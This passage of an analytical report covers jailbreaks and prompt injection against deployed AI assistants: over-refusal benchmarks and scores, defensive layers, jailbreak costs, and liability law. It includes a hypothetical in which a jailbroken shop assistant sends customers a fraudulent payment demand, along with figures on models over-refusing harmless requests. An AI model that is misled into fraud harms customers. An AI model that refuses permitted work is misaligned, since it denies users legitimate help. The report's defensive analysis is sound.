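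Wrongful blocks also affect some customers more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that they increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. A laboratory supplier could therefore see a much higher rate than the 0.05% average. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 were a more extreme case. The company expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger them, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*.

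### Measuring safety and usefulness together

Scale AI's Fortress benchmark uses pairs of hostile and harmless prompts to measure both harmful answers and over-refusal. In one pair, the hostile prompt asks how robbers could repeat a famous 1950 heist against modern security systems, and the harmless one asks for the history of the heist. Experts write four to seven yes-or-no questions for each hostile prompt to check whether an answer contains particular harmful details. Three language models answer these questions by majority vote. The risk score is the average percentage of questions that get a yes, so it measures how much harmful content the answers contain rather than how many attacks succeeded. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the tested model refuses.

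Scale AI published these scores in September 2025. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 61.68 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

A provider can make a model safer without making it less useful if it gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Moving the threshold on the same classifier only trades one kind of error for the other. The models at the two ends of the table seem to fit a simple trade-off, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused a fifth of harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 refused almost none but answered nearly everything. The models in between show that the trade-off isn't fixed. Scale AI ranked o3 level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on risk,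 although o3 refused about a third as many harmless prompts, and Claude 4 Opus did better than the older Claude 3.5 Haiku on both measures.

These models are now old. By October 2026 the best risk score on the benchmark had fallen to 5.78, a modest improvement from 8.24 in 2025, according to Scale Labs, the company's benchmark site. The next two scores were 8.24 and 9.48. Scale AI gives two models from 2026 worse scores, 20.22 for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.52 for Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning. The headline ranking uses risk alone, so a buyer also needs the over-refusal score to judge whether the leader is the better product.

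The benchmark's harmless prompts are deliberately closer to dangerous subjects than most customers' questions are, so an over-refusal score of 2 does not mean that a shop's model would refuse 2% of customers' requests. The benchmark also leaves out hacking and uses only single messages.

Providers' claims about over-refusal are hard to check. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 leading models on biology research requests, notes that companies now compete openly on how rarely they refuse harmless requests, but that no shared evidence supports their claims for scientific work. It uses sets of three requests that differ only in the biological target and its risk class, so that differences in refusals reflect the target and not the phrasing.

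### After the model has been fooled

The safeguards a provider builds into the model itself stop helping once a jailbreak or injection works. The other safeguards vary a good deal in how much they can still protect the furniture shop and its customers.

| Measure | Who controls it | What it does once an attacker has fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Provider | Nothing, because it has already failed |
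| Written instructions | Deployer | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Classifiers | Mostly the provider | May still block a forbidden answer, unless the same attack also fools them |
| Account monitoring | Mostly the provider | Can stop repeated misuse, usually after the first success |
| Patches | Provider | Protect later customers but not the first victims |
| Limited permissions | Deployer | Cap what the attacker can take or change |
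| Identity and authority checks in code | Deployer | Stop actions that the user has no right to request |
| Human approval | Deployer | Stops a harmful action if the employee notices it |
| Logs | Deployer | Help staff find and reverse the damage |

Classifiers often miss an attack on a shop because they are built to detect forbidden content. A request to refund order 4471 contains nothing about weapons or malicious software, even when it comes from an attacker. The check in ordinary code tests whether the customer paid for that order, so a persuasive conversation can't change the result.

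Permissions and approvals reduce the savings the shop hoped to get from an assistant. In an invented example, suppose the shop handles 100 refunds a day and an employee takes two minutes to approve one. If the assistant can refund up to $50 without approval, 60 refunds a day might need approval, which would take two hours. Raising the limit to $500 might leave only ten to approve, which would take 20 minutes, but an attacker who fooled the assistant could get up to ten times as much from each refund. A daily cap on total automatic refunds would limit the damage from a repeated attack and add hardly any work on normal days.

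Human approval is also less reliable than a limit in code. The employee needs to see the order record itself, because a fooled assistant may write a misleading summary of it. People who approve hundreds of routine requests also stop reading them closely. At the software company described earlier, human review of code became less common after AI multiplied the number of changes. Shops get more from approval if they reserve it for rare, expensive actions.

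Ordinary code cannot stop misuse that stays within the rules, such as a $40 refund that a dishonest customer talks the assistant into granting on a real order. It also can't do much about harm that consists only of text. If a stranger gets the assistant to write a convincing fraudulent message, no payment or database check applies, so only the model's training and the filters can prevent it.

### Perfect resistance and expensive attacks

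Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence against jailbreaks is perfectly robust, and Anthropic says the same of every AI system on the market. Both statements describe experience so far, so they don't prove that no model can ever be made completely resistant, as people in the field often say. A model that refused everything would be a trivial exception, since it would never give a harmful answer. Even so, testers still got some harmful information out of the prototype that refused 44% of traffic.

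If a pest-control chemist and a poisoner type the same question, a filter that checks only the text must allow both or block both, however well it was trained. Providers can distinguish some of these users by checking who they are, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners, but such checks are vulnerable to stolen accounts and dishonest customers.

An imperfect defence can still stop most attackers, because most have limited time and money. Testers reported needing an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's older design. They needed 100 hours for the only one they found for the exchange classifier. A successful jailbreak can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues used two jailbreak methods on Claude Opus 4 and asked it difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method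 and to 32% with the other. An attacker without expert knowledge would therefore get many wrong answers and be unable to identify them. The researchers warn that others will probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Partial protection helps most against tasks with many steps. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the success rate of their best tester. If a process has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers to all ten only 0.6% of the time. An attacker who can retry each step will do better, but every retry gives the provider another chance to notice. The calculation doesn't apply where one success is enough, as when an attacker steals an API key.

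*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the weakest models are weak because of choices their developers made. Every weakness that FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack, and other companies already use defences against each class in their products. FAR.AI has based its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on those defences, and a government could require the standard when it buys AI systems. The evidence supports the argument for the two models that failed badly, since two competitors withstood the same attacks. There is less evidence about how much further the best models can improve.

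Making jailbreaks harder protects some people more than others. Somebody who wants an undeserved refund on a chair won't spend 30 hours on a jailbreak, but a state intelligence service can assign a team for months. A strong classifier mainly delays that kind of attacker, and the delay is useful only if the provider is monitoring for attempts and can patch quickly. The furniture shop gains little from the classifiers in these tests, because they guard against weapons of mass destruction. A programmer can add a refund limit in perhaps an afternoon, and it will hold against both attackers.

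## Who answers for the harm when a deployed model is jailbroken?

Suppose the furniture shop never added such limits, and lets its assistant send customers messages about their deliveries. The provider had trained the model not to write fraudulent messages, and the shop had instructed it never to ask for money. An attacker jailbreaks the assistant in the public chat window and gets it to tell another customer, in the shop's name, that her sofa will arrive only if she pays a $600 customs charge into a bank account. The account belongs to the attacker, and the customer pays and loses her money.

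She can claim from the shop, the shop can try to recover its loss from the provider, and either of them can pursue the attacker. A different body of law governs each claim.

### The customer's claim against the shop

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal that did not involve a jailbreak. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to pay.

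Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website". He ordered the airline to pay the C$650.88 difference in fares plus interest and fees, a total of C$812.02.

Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The furniture shop's customer could probably prove four of them.

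| The customer must show that... | Air Canada | The furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| the company owed her a duty of care | Yes, because Moffatt was a customer | Yes, for the same reason |
| the statement was untrue or misleading | Yes, and the airline had admitted it | Yes |
| the company was negligent | Yes, it took too little care over accuracy | Uncertain |
| she reasonably relied on the statement | Yes | Probably, unless the request looked suspicious |
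| relying on it cost her money | C$650.88 | $600 |

The customer would find negligence hard to prove. Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer to an ordinary question, and the airline offered no evidence of how the chatbot worked. The shop, however, could reply that a criminal had manipulated its assistant despite sensible precautions, and reasonable care does not require perfect protection. The customer would therefore do better to argue that the shop was careless with permissions. Any stranger could talk to the assistant, yet the shop let it send messages to other customers with no check in ordinary code, although the NCSC had publicly warned firms about confusable models.

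Small changes to the facts would change the result. If the attacker had diverted a refund that the shop owed her, she would hardly need to prove negligence, because a debtor who pays the wrong person normally still owes the money. A customer who jailbreaks the assistant and gets it to promise him a sofa for one dollar has a very weak claim, since he cannot reasonably have relied on the promise. A stranger who receives a fraudulent message but has never bought anything from the shop also has a weaker claim, because Rivers derived the duty of care from the relationship between a company and its customer.

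Lawyers disagree about how much weight the ruling deserves. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it a milestone, but one that develops existing law only incrementally. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list for legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

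For jailbreaks, Hedley's caution seems right. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee spoke for Air Canada. The airline relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a disclaimer would have protected it. The conversation also took place 19 days before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot was probably not a language model of the current kind. The ruling is good support for saying that a firm cannot treat its chatbot as a separate party, but much weaker support for making the firm pay whenever an attacker defeats the chatbot's safeguards.

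### Europe's new product liability rules

In the EU, a claimant can sometimes avoid the problem of negligence altogether. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took every care. It covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, until a correction in May 2026.)

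Several of the rules fit jailbreaks well. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party helps cause the damage, and the European Union's explanatory recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A contract cannot exclude liability to the injured person. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the injured person need only show that a defect is likely. The defect is then presumed unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption.

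None of this would get the customer her $600 back. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Under its recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. This excludes much of the harm an attacker is likely to cause through a shop's assistant. The customer may still have a claim under national contract or negligence law.

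She would have a stronger claim if the assistant belonged to a photo storage service and the attacker had made it delete her family pictures. Lost private files count as damage unless she can restore them at no cost. The storage firm would probably be the manufacturer of the assistant, and the model's provider could be liable as the manufacturer of a component. If both are liable, she can claim the full amount from either.

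The two firms would then have to settle the matter between themselves. The maker of a component is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product maker's instructions. A provider would argue that the model was adequate and that the storage firm should not have let it delete files without confirmation.

A product is "defective" if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, a test that is hard to apply to a model that can be jailbroken. Experts have broken every model they have tested thoroughly, so a court that treated any successful jailbreak as proof of a defect would in effect find every model on sale defective. The existence of a better product does not prove a defect either, so a claimant could not win merely by showing that two rival models withstood FAR.AI's attacks. But a manufacturer can plead ignorance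 of a defect only if nobody could have discovered it with the knowledge available at the time. That defence looks weak when the type of attack is well known, and all the weaknesses that FAR.AI found were of known types.

A firm that builds on an open-weight model may have to bear the loss alone. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a firm that puts such software into a commercial product remains liable for it. A technology company's free release of a model may still count as commercial, for example if the company supplies it in exchange for personal data.

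### Recovering the loss from the provider or the attacker

If the shop compensates its customers, its claim against the provider depends mainly on their contract. Suppliers of business software commonly promise little about results and cap what they will pay, often at the fees for a certain period. Suppose the shop pays $200 a month and its contract has a cap of one year's fees. If 50 customers lose $600 each, the shop may owe them $30,000 but can recover at most $2,400, or 8%. (The figures and the cap are invented.)

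Even to get that much, the shop would have to show that the provider broke a promise, which is hard when providers state that no safeguard is perfect. The provider might answer that the shop itself broke the terms, for instance by giving the assistant powers the terms forbid. A firm should therefore check before deployment whether the contract promises any specific safeguard and which precautions it makes the firm responsible for.

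European law does little to improve the shop's position. The Directive's ban on contractual exclusions protects the injured person, not a business that bought the model. A firm that has compensated someone under the Directive can seek a contribution from others who are liable, but national law governs that claim. A small software supplier can also agree in advance with the product's manufacturer that the supplier will owe no contribution.

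The attacker is most clearly at fault, since fraud is unlawful almost everywhere. But the shop may know only a false name and a network address, and the bank account may belong to someone whose identity the attacker stole. A cross-border lawsuit would cost far more than $600. The shop's logs may help the police find the attacker, and without them the shop might not be able to show what happened.

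### What regulators can demand

The EU's AI Act regulates AI before anyone is harmed, and the duties it imposes depend on the type of model or system. In the Act's terms, a shop that puts its own assistant into service under its own name can be the "provider" of that AI system, while the company that developed the model is the provider of the model.

*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to test them with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, these duties apply whether the model is sold alone or inside another product. They have applied since August 2025. The Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026, according to the dates in Eduverse's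 *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

The Act defines a systemic risk by its effect on the whole EU market, so one $600 fraud does not qualify. A jailbreak that worked on thousands of shops' assistants might qualify, because the definition includes harm that can spread at scale from a model to the products built on it.

Stricter rules apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises one that requires protection against cyberattacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk fields. A shop's delivery assistant would not normally count as high-risk, but a system that scores job applications would. Such a system should resist attacks like instructions hidden in a CV.

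These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They will apply to systems in the listed fields from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Firms that already have a system in use by then generally need to comply only if they significantly change its design, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruiter that installs a scoring tool in 2026 may therefore never have to meet the standard unless it makes such a change.

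The same law contains the Act's closest equivalent to a legal standard for resisting jailbreaks, but it covers only sexual images. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that can foreseeably produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have adequate safeguards. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), explains that adequate safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The safeguards must account for foreseeable ways to bypass them, and the provider must respond when people report new ones. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material, so using a poorly protected system for something lawful does not break it.

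That approach can work for other harms. It allows for occasional safeguard failures but does not excuse a provider that ignores a published jailbreak. It also makes the company that puts the system on the market responsible for safeguards.

The Omnibus also sets which authority enforces the Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms, so it would supervise Meta's support assistant for Instagram. A national authority would normally supervise the furniture shop's assistant. Neither authority compensates the customer, and the AI Office's fines go into the EU's budget.

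### The American position

In the United States, the customer would depend mostly on state law. Courts in most states do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses either, so she would have to rely on contract, negligence or consumer protection law. The two systems differ more when someone is physically injured. EU law treats software as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether it is one.

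Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An audit could show how a careful company protects its models. That might help a customer prove that another company was careless, though the audit alone would not get her any compensation.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue a hacker, usually if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. The shop's losses might reach that amount, but one customer's $600 loss would not. It is also uncertain whether typing a jailbreak into a public chat window counts as unauthorised access. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people do not exceed authorised access under the Act merely by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. The attacker was allowed to use the chat window, but arguably not to reach other customers through it.

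### Who should bear the loss?

Economists who study law often recommend placing a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose fraudulent messages cost a typical shop $500 a year. A limit on which messages the assistant may send costs the shop $200 a year and prevents 90% of the loss. Better safety training costs the provider $100 for each shop it serves and prevents 60%. (All the figures are invented, and the two measures work independently.)

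| Precaution | Cost | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Provider's training | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| Shop's limit | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| Both | $300 | $20 | $320 |

The shop's limit is the best choice here, and a shop that bears the loss has a reason to install it. If the provider had to pay for all the harm, the shop would save $200 by not installing the limit. The provider cannot see what the assistant can access or whom it can write to, so it would have to treat every customer as risky, and it would probably raise its prices and block more harmless requests.

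The result reverses when the harm is only text, because the shop's limit can't prevent it and the provider's training is the better precaution. The provider is also the only one who can repair a hosted model. If contracts cap the provider's liability at a small sum, it has less reason to pay for repairs, especially since a small shop can rarely judge how robust a model is before buying it.

The customer could have done the least to prevent the harm. She did not choose the model, and she cannot know whether the training or the permissions failed. It seems fairest for the shop to compensate her first, and for the provider to reimburse the shop if the jailbreak would have succeeded despite sensible limits. The Directive comes fairly close to this for the damage it covers, because the injured person can claim from either firm and leave them to argue about the cause. It does not cover stolen money,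 so there she depends on national law and on whether the shop can pay.

### What courts have yet to decide

No court appears to have ruled on whether a company must compensate a customer after someone else jailbreaks its assistant. The new Directive covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so no court has yet been able to apply it to such an assistant. An older assistant stays under the old rules until its maker substantially modifies it, and courts will have to decide whether replacing the underlying model counts as a substantial modification.

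They will also have to decide whether a model's answer counts as software or information, because the Directive treats software, but not information, as a product. If a jailbroken assistant gives a customer dangerous instructions for stripping varnish and she is injured, her lawyer will blame defective software, while the company will argue that she was harmed by information, as if she had followed bad advice in a book.

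Binding precedents mostly come from higher courts, and claims as small as Moffatt's rarely justify an appeal. The first binding ruling on a jailbreak is therefore more likely to follow a very large loss or a joint claim by many customers of the same firm.
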